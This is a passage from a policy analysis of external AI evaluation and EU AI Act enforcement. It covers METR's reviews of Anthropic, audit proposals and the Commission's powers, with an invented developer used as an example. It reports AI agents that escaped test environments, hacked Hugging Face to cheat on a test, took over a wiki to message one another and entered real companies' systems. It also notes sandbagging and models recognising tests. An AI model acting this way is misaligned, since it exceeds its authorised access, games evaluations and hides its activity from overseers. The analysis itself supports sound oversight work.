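METR's reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters as much as its agreement. If the risk was low because the models were well aligned, the conclusion might also apply to the next model trained in the same way. If the models were merely not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion becomes less reassuring with every improvement in capability. A company that quoted only METR's overall conclusion in a Model Report would omit this reason, which is the best predictor of how long the conclusion will remain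 valid.

The internal version of the report also contained examples, withheld from the public, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way of knowing it.

Other work by METR supports this. METR reports that in March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a colleague from Redwood Research, which also revealed new vulnerabilities. Weak monitoring is probably a problem across the industry, and outsiders found these flaws quickly once they were allowed to try.

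The review of the risk report is an expert opinion on Anthropic's own assessment, like a referee's report on a scientific paper. The reviewers ran no tests of their own on the models for it and did not check whether Anthropic had complied with the law, so it is neither a model evaluation nor an audit. Such an opinion can expose a weak argument, but the referee usually has to take the data on trust.

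### When the best evidence is secret

METR had far more access when it examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Using AI to improve AI could shorten the time a company has to notice new dangers and prepare for them. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

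METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which show how such a difference can arise. According to the public version, AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

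Both versions are consistent with a figure slightly below two, but they suggest very different levels of certainty. An error of 2 percent would be enough to raise 1.97 above two. If a signatory of the Code used such a number to define a risk tier, almost any safety margin would require it to treat the tier as reached.

METR's own investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

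A UK House of Commons committee then asked for the full text. In a reply of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". According to White's summary of the findings, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

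The refusal is understandable if the evidence would help competitors go faster, since a faster race would increase the danger under investigation. But the case shows that a company's lack of a veto over publication can mean little. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing its verdict, yet readers still have to accept that verdict largely on METR's reputation. METR's table of omissions is the best part of the arrangement because it at least lets readers see which conclusions they cannot check.

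### Proposals for real audits

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Several organisations have proposed partial solutions.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluators try to verify or disprove each one and publish the result. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this design. One claim is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A reviewer with access to the logs can look for a counterexample, which is much harder with a general promise to "deploy responsibly".

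The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets out the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. A common format would let readers compare the conditions of a six-week engagement at one company with those of a four-month engagement at another without piecing them together from blog posts.

The most ambitious proposal comes from AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing founded by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to confidential information. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much trust an audit deserves, from AAL-1,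 a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors.

The levels are useful because "independently assessed" can describe anything from a week of access to a finished model to months inside the company. None of the 2026 arrangements comes close to the top of the scale. METR's arrangement with Anthropic has the necessary continuity, but evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access are poorly placed to detect what it is determined to hide.

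An audit also needs obligations clear enough to check, and a signatory's Framework already supplies many of them. An auditor could determine whether Halden applied its 50 percent tier as written, and whether its list of failures to follow the Framework was complete. But an auditor who checked only these points would give a clean report to a company that had set a lenient tier and followed it. Audits would therefore have to supplement expert evaluations and criticism of the criteria themselves.

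### Independence, expertise and access

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted.

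METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and its criticism of Anthropic's report suggests that it is not a captive reviewer. Still, readers cannot tell how much harsher a reviewer without such ties would have been. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but they do not address friendships. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and "cool off periods". Such rules can limit the problem without excluding everyone who has ever worked alongside an AI developer.

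Applying accountants' rules unchanged would exclude them all and leave very few people able to do the work. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the task. More money is going into evaluation. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But the more of this money comes from developers, the more evaluators will depend on them. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has an interest in the technology's success.

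Dividing the work would help. A firm with no ties to AI developers could check dates, approvals, versions and missing records, since this requires training in auditing and some technical help but no industry connections. The few specialists could then concentrate on the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, made the related point, reported by EconoTimes, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second team can repeat a test, readers don't need to rely as heavily on the first team's independence.

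Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. The right to publish gives METR some leverage, since expelling it after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic. That leverage would be weakest in a crisis, when a company might decide that embarrassment was the lesser harm. Only a legal duty can solve this problem. Illinois will introduce one for large developers in 2028, and the European Commission can already appoint experts to evaluate a model.

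Developers can fairly reply that every outsider with deep access gives thieves another possible way in. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI work on site with company equipment, which reduces the risk but also lets the company see more of what they are doing.

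Security is a weaker reason to withhold evidence from a regulator that already handles such material. The AI Office receives Model Reports without commercial redactions, but the Code requires companies to attach outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A company could therefore give the AI Office its own full account of a model but only a redacted version of the outside criticism. Every contract with an evaluator should let the evaluator send the complete report directly to the AI Office.

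## How the European Commission examines a model and its documents

The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, so it does not have to rely on what companies and their evaluators choose to send. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and it can impose fines. The AI Office does most of this work and prefers to begin with informal discussion, but companies have more reason to be frank when they know a formal demand may follow.

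Articles 89 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act set out the European Commission's powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the procedure for testing models and imposing fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), after a public consultation on a draft that spring.

### Monitoring and complaints

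The AI Office needs no particular reason to start monitoring. *Article 89* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows it to take "the necessary actions" to check that providers comply with the Act and that signatories follow the Code, so it can start examining a Framework or Model Report the day it arrives. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that the Commission, in its guidelines, warns companies that have not signed the Code that they will receive more frequent requests and have to give more detail.

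Article 89 also gives downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model, a right to complain. A complaint must describe the facts, identify the relevant rule and explain why the complainant believes the model's provider broke it. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints in any official EU language, but not anonymous ones. Employees and others with a professional connection to a provider can use a separate, anonymous whistleblower tool.

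Members of the public have no formal right to complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes these breaches. An academic who found a way past the safeguards of H1, the model from the invented company Halden, could still write to the AI Office.

Downstream providers have the right to complain but may be afraid to use it. A company whose product runs on H1 could lose access to the model, or pay more for it, after complaining about Halden. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) therefore asked for an explicit rule that keeps complainants' identities confidential. The Commission promises on its website to handle complaints confidentially, but the final regulation contains no such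 rule. Under the regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings agrees that the accused provider's side may get access to them. The complainant can ask for redactions, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document entirely, but a small company could hardly count on that when deciding whether to complain.

If a complaint does lead to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing them.

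### Alerts from the scientific panel

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk group, for example because a provider has failed to notify the Commission.

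*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of all panel members, at least 31 of the 60, must support an alert. Once the AI Office has all the information it has asked for, it has two weeks to use its powers or close the matter. The provider does not have to do anything at this stage. If the AI Office decides to use its powers, it must first inform the AI Board, and three panel members advise on the next steps.

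The panel cannot demand information from a provider directly. If at least a third of its members agree, it can ask the AI Office to have the Commission send the provider a request, but the AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If the request is sent, only the members working on the task see the answer. The panel may therefore have to base an alert on published research and its members' own tests.

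Panel members are also paid only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so they apparently receive nothing for preparing an alert on their own initiative. This is a false economy, because an alert is most useful when the AI Office has missed the problem.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can formally request any documentation the Act requires, and any other information it needs to assess compliance, without suspecting wrongdoing. The AI Office could ask Halden for the list of times it failed to follow its Framework, the board's papers on the failed safeguard test in April, or the terms it offered to outside evaluators. The Code does not require Halden to file any of these automatically.

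The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines. The Act sets no minimum deadline. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm the investigation. Lawyers may send the answer, but the provider remains fully responsible for it.

Under the implementing regulation, a digital document counts as received on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, which may be later than the day the company submitted it. A company that submits its answer on the last evening could therefore miss the deadline.

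An answer can be incomplete even if every figure in it is accurate. Suppose the AI Office asks Halden for every test of H1's cyber safeguards, and Halden sends the passing results from May but leaves out the failed round in April. The Commission could fine Halden for this answer even if the improved filter works perfectly. It would not have to prove that Halden meant to hide anything, because negligence is enough.

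### Testing the model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance when the information the Office has obtained is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must consult the AI Board but does not need the Board's approval.

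An evaluation of the provider's compliance is the closest thing to an audit in the EU's rules for these models. The AI Office decides whether to carry one out, and no rule requires it to publish a conclusion.

Before asking for access to a model, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its tests and safeguards. If the AI Office still wants to test the model, the Commission adopts a decision specifying the kind of access, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for several kinds of access, each of which would help answer a different question about H1.

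| Access | What it could show about H1 |
|---|---|
| The programming interface (API) that customers use | Whether attacks get past the filter on the released version |
| Internal access | What H1 can do without the filter or refusal training |
| Source code | Whether the filter covers every route to the model |
| Weights (the model's learned numbers) | How easily a thief could remove its refusals by retraining it |
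| Hosting infrastructure | Whether customers get the same version that the Commission tested |
| The system's state while the model runs | Whether signals inside H1 suggest that it recognises a test |

Under the regulation, the Commission's access may include everything the provider's employees have, but "is not limited to" that. The main restriction is that access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. For instance, a check on H1's copyright policy would hardly justify demanding its weights.

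Deep access matters because a model may underperform on purpose, or "sandbag". Uuk cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in which METR warned that its own setup was "not robust to sandbagging". With access to the weights, the Commission could retrain a model to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not reveal.

Providers must also remove technical obstacles that would materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum connection speeds. This should prevent providers from technically complying while giving testers a connection so slow that they run out of time.

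The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging that could track the Commission's testers, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, Halden could read the test questions as they came in and block only those attacks.

### Who tests for the Commission

The Commission can appoint outside experts, who work for it rather than for the provider. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel.

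When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources shared with an AI provider. It also looks at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and at the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission. Each expert must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close family members.

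None of these ties automatically excludes an expert. A laboratory that Halden paid to attack H1 in April could test H1 for the Commission in September. Uuk wanted stricter rules, but only from August 2028, because there are still so few qualified evaluators. From then on, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. The Commission would also have to consider ties from the previous three years to the provider under evaluation, the same period the European Medicines Agency uses for its experts' past employment in the pharmaceutical industry.

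This timetable makes sense because the people who know most about testing these models have often worked for the companies that make them. Uuk also proposed that experts be barred from joining a provider for 12 months after their appointment. The final text has no such ban, although the hope of a well-paid job could influence an expert as much as a past contract. A ban would make the work less attractive to specialists, so the Commission might have to pay them more.

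A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This strict standard stops companies from delaying an evaluation by challenging one expert after another.

### Commitments and orders

During a structured dialogue, the provider of a systemic-risk model may offer to reduce a risk. The Commission can then make that promise binding and declare that no further action is needed. For example, Halden might promise to keep checking the identity of everyone who connects H1 to outside networks. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can settle a case without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

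Such an agreement can reduce a risk much sooner than a long dispute would, but a weak promise could end a case that deserved a full investigation. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its promise, if the decision to close them relied on misleading information, or if the systemic risks change significantly.

Without an agreement, the Commission can "request" measures under the European Commission's *Article 93*. Despite the polite wording, these requests work like orders, because a provider that ignores one can be fined. The Commission can require a provider to:

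- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representatives of foreign companies;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The first power does not cover Article 55, which contains the four duties for systemic-risk models. If Halden had never assessed the risks from H1, the Commission could fine it, but this power would not clearly let the Commission order Halden to do the assessment. A recital that Springlex reproduces describes such orders as a way to enforce providers' obligations in general, but a recital cannot add a power that the article leaves out. The threat of a fine would probably persuade most companies to do the work.

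The second power is also limited, because it requires an evaluation. The AI Office would have to test the model before it could order better safeguards, even if the Model Report already contained alarming results.

The power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition and requires only that the measure is "necessary and appropriate". The most severe measure oddly has the loosest test, but this allows the Commission to act before a long evaluation is complete. A recall would achieve much less if the model's weights were public, since nobody could retrieve all the copies.

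Before such an order, the provider normally has at least 10 working days to respond. This right comes from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a general law on product safety checks. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives the provision that extends it to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission must also state the exact grounds for the order and explain how the provider can challenge it. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

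The implementing regulation adds interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. The Commission can impose these measures only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine if a provider, intentionally or negligently:

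- breaks the relevant rules of the Act;
- fails to answer a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- refuses access for an evaluation;
- fails to carry out a measure under Article 93.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

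| Worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €30 billion | €900 million | €900 million |

For the smallest of these companies, the maximum fine is 3.75 percent of turnover. Under the interpretation in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, the rule applies to the turnover of the whole group, so the maximum could be far higher for a company that belongs to a larger group. A developer with sales of €400 million in a group with sales of €30 billion would then face a maximum fine of €900 million instead of €15 million.

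These are upper limits. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds, including refusing information or access, although Christoph states that refusal carries a lower maximum of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. Under that lower maximum, a company with a turnover of €30 billion could have hidden a serious breach by refusing to cooperate, and risked a fine of €300 million instead of up to €900 million for the breach.

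A single fine may still be a weak way to make a company hand over documents quickly. Other EU laws allow periodic penalties, which grow for as long as a company fails to comply. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention such payments, but neither sets their amount or the conditions for imposing them. Uuk pointed out this omission in the draft, and the final text did not correct it. The Commission's legal basis for charging Halden by the day would therefore be uncertain.

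### The provider's defence

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. At the maximum of 4,700 characters per page, that allows more than 35,000 words. Most providers should be able to explain themselves in that space, but three weeks is a short time to write a reply, especially since the provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings.

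The provider gets every document that the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider names in advance can read the complete file on its behalf, and they may not share what they read with the company. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents from them too. Halden's outside lawyers could therefore examine a rival's confidential test results to check whether the Commission had treated both companies alike, but they could not pass those results to Halden's engineers to improve H1.

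Companies have to identify their secrets and justify each claim of secrecy if the Commission asks. If they do not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission wants to disclose something despite a claim, the owner has one week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

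The Commission normally has five years from a breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, the five years start when it ends. Any step in the investigation, including an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when the case is before the Court of Justice.

Suppose Halden's incomplete answer about H1 dates from 1 September 2027 and counts as a single act. The Commission would have until September 2032 to fine Halden. A new request for documents in March 2032 would restart the five-year limit and extend it to March 2037. Another request in 2036 could extend it only to September 2037, because of the ten-year maximum. The Code would allow Halden to discard its detailed files on H1 before then, when their retention period ends in June 2037. A company under investigation would be wise to keep its files until the case is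 over.

The provider can appeal to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine without sending the case back to the Commission. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, though certain steps can restart or suspend that period.

### How the rules changed after the consultation

CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, raised objections to the draft in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). Uuk welcomed the strongest powers the draft gave the Commission and wanted to extend some of them. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes parts of the draft, so readers can see some of the changes.

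| Subject | What the industry association wanted | What the Future of Life Institute wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | APIs first, with deeper access only where needed | Deep access, including to versions without safeguards | Deep access, with no explicit mention of versions without safeguards |
| Logging | No power to switch it off | Keep the power | Providers may have to "disable" logging, but no longer to "disable and remove" it |
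| Experts | A formal right to object | Public declarations of interest and stricter exclusions | A right to object, and declarations, but no automatic exclusions |
| Interim measures | Delete them | Allow them throughout proceedings | Only before proceedings open |
| Time to reply | At least four weeks | No request | At least 21 days, up from 14 |
| Length of reply | Exceptions to the 50-page limit | No request | 50 pages, with no exceptions |
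| Reopening a case | Only for significant new evidence | No request | "At any time" removed, but the list of reasons is not exhaustive |
| Results of evaluations | No request | Published summaries | No duty to publish |

The industry gained some procedural rights, but the Commission kept nearly all its powers. CCIA Europe also argued that access to a model should be a last resort. Under Article 92, this is true when the AI Office wants to check compliance, because the existing information must first be insufficient, but not when it investigates systemic risks.

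CCIA Europe has a stronger case on logging. Providers must protect their models against theft, and they may miss an intruder if they cannot see who is using their systems. But if they can also see every test question, they may adapt the model to the test. The regulation requires logging to stop only "to the extent necessary", so the Commission could let Halden record who connects and when, but not what the testers ask or how H1 answers.

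CCIA Europe objects more fundamentally to interim measures, arguing that the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to give itself a power that the AI Act does not contain. The Act authorises the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and to set safeguards for proceedings that may lead to fines, and an emergency sales ban does not easily fit either category.

The Commission may be able to avoid this dispute by using Article 93, which already lets it restrict a model without an evaluation and, in an urgent case, without hearing the provider first. The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring an Article 93 order, whereas Article 101, which covers fines, does not mention interim measures. CCIA Europe's complaint that providers would have no right to be heard is weaker, because the general product-safety rules probably give them a hearing afterwards.

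The lack of published results is a more serious weakness than any the industry complains about. If the AI Office evaluates H1 and takes no action, Halden's customers may never learn whether the model did well or the tests were inconclusive, or even that an evaluation took place. Uuk proposed publishing summaries with trade secrets removed. Even a page stating which version the AI Office tested, for which risks, and with what kind of access, would help outside researchers decide where to look next.

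## Incident reports and the first enforcement of the EU rules

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Much of the public record of enforcement since then concerns these incidents, which also led to a dispute about whether the rules apply to a model that its developer has never released.

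### What an incident report contains

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it gives no number of days. Under Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories have fixed deadlines and a fixed list of contents. Their initial report covers seven points:

- when the incident started and ended;
- the harm, and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved;
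- the material that shows the model's role;
- what the company has done or plans to do in response;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

The final report adds a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. It also includes related patterns from the company's monitoring of the model, such as data on near misses. If a company does not yet know something, it says so in the report, so an unfinished investigation does not justify filing the initial report late.

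The time limit depends on the type of harm (Measure 9.3).

| Harm | Time limit for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

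Companies must report a cyberattack sooner than a death, probably because the attack may still be spreading while the company writes its report. The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model played a part, even an indirect one. The company cannot wait for proof if it reasonably suspects that the model led to the harm.

Suppose that on Friday 1 October 2027 a hospital tells Halden, the invented company, that a customer used H1 to break into the hospital's network. Halden finds the attack in its own logs the same day.

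| Date | What Halden does |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2027 | Sends the initial report, if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |
| 6 October 2027 | Sends the initial report, if the attack was only a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 3 November and 1 December 2027 | Sends updates, at least every four weeks after a report on 6 October |
| 10 December 2027 | Resolves the incident |
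| 8 February 2028 | Sends the final report, at most 60 days later |
| 8 February 2033 | May discard the last records, five years after their date |

The first deadline falls on a Sunday. The Code refers to "business days" elsewhere but not here, so Halden should not assume it has until Monday.

To resolve the incident under the Code's definition, Halden must do more than close the attacker's account. It must also repair the harm where possible, and assess and reduce the systemic risks connected with it. The incident may also require an update to H1's Model Report. Halden must keep its records of the incident for five years and the detailed files on H1's safety measures for ten. It could therefore discard the evidence of a safeguard's failure while still having to keep the description of that safeguard's intended operation.

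The deadlines depend on when a company learns of an incident, so a company might benefit from not looking hard for incidents. Measure 9.1 is meant to prevent this by requiring signatories to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report a problem.

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that filing a report does not amount to admitting wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A company may well doubt it, since a frank root cause analysis would help the Commission build a case against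 the company. But a company that does not report an incident risks a fine for that alone if someone else discovers it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

In the four incidents that matter most for the EU rules, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) reached systems that belonged to someone else.

In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Outside researchers published an account on 11 September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission then acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed the report the AI Act required.

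Also in the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months. They wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company confirmed this on 5 September, after outside researchers had found the posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that the Commission had received an incident report but would not disclose when. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident before or after it became public.

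In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on a test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters, 31 July). Officials said they were in direct contact with the two companies and expected more information from them. They gave no dates, so it is unclear whether either company met the Code's five-day limit for reporting a serious breach.

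Google disclosed a similar problem on 18 September. During a test, a Gemini model had guessed credentials that it treated as part of the exercise, and then entered three real companies' systems.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. The wiki incident is harder to classify because the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI used its usual procedure for security incidents after the Hugging Face attack but treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that the agents behaved in ways OpenAI had not intended.

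OpenAI argued that it and other developers "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment" (Euronews, 2026). This is partly right. The Code sets its deadlines according to the harm that resulted, and it defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company can be required to update its Model Report after a near miss, and related near misses belong in the report on a serious incident. But a near miss on its own requires no incident report, and the wiki case may have been a near miss.

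Requiring reports only after harm is a poor rule for loss of control, one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. A model's first escape may do little damage, and the AI Office would learn the most from hearing about it then. The Code should require a short notice within a few days whenever a model leaves a test environment without permission, whether or not it causes harm. Companies would send some trivial notices, but a one-page notice would take little time to write or read.

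No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Fortune (2026), so the EU filing may have been the only mandatory disclosure.

### Whether the rules cover unreleased models

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use.

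Under a narrow reading, the exclusion places a model that has never been on the market outside the definition. Nobody then has duties under Article 55 for that model, and its developer need not report what the model does in a test. The reference to development would mean only that a company releasing a model must account for risks that arose while it was building the model.

Many lawyers seem to find this reading plausible. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question in October, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the lawyers' objection that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's reach. A month earlier, Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, had told Soares that there was no clear consensus. Gori called the Act "product legislation", built around concepts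 such as placing on the market, which are hard to apply when a model that has not been sold attacks a real system.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Commission's July 2025 guidelines similarly count all of the provider's work on a model after that run starts, before or after release, as part of the model's life. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could reject this interpretation.

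The Act's notification rule supports the Commission's position, since a company may have to report a model many months before release, which would be strange if the Act applied only to released models. Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But the same recital excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release, so both sides can cite it.

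Another argument concerns "testing in real world conditions", which Article 2(8) leaves outside the research exemption. The phrase refers to planned trials, and OpenAI had meant its test to stay inside a closed environment. But Hugging Face is a real service, so a model that attacks it is in some sense operating in the real world. A court might hesitate to exempt a company that loses control of a test when one that plans a real-world trial would have duties.

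The dispute also extends to signatories of the Code. They promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which seems to match the Commission's reading, but the Act's definition prevails where the Code uses a term that the Act defines. A signatory could therefore argue that an unreleased research model does not count under the Code.

The facts of the Hugging Face attack may make the legal question less important. OpenAI stated that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it never released. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the other model involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI could not use the exclusion to avoid its duties for Sol's part in the attack.

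The research model might be covered too, because versions from one pre-training run count as one model. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI had released any other version from that run. But under the same rule, OpenAI would have until August 2027 to comply if the first version was on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

The Commission's reading is convincing for a model that a company plans to release, because the company can hardly assess the risks of development if it may ignore them until development is over. The reading is weaker for a model that the company never intends to release. If the Court of Justice chose the narrow reading, it would leave a serious gap, since some of the most capable models may stay inside the company, like the one Anthropic disclosed in August. Legislators would then need to extend at least the reporting duty to internal models.

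Even if the duties apply, the Commission's strongest powers fit these cases poorly, because it cannot withdraw a model from a market the model never entered. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a provider can also say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down one model and started using another. Pandit suggested checking whether companies keep their promises under the Code, and specifying which safeguards regulators could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company solves its safety problems. Such measures would do more than a sales ban to prevent another escape from a test.

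Other laws may apply where the AI Act does not. Gori mentioned the Product Liability Directive, an EU law that lets manufacturers argue in their defense that they lost control of a product unwillingly. With an AI agent, a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the developer did not want the attack, or whether what the developer did to prevent it also matters.

### From informal talks to possible proceedings

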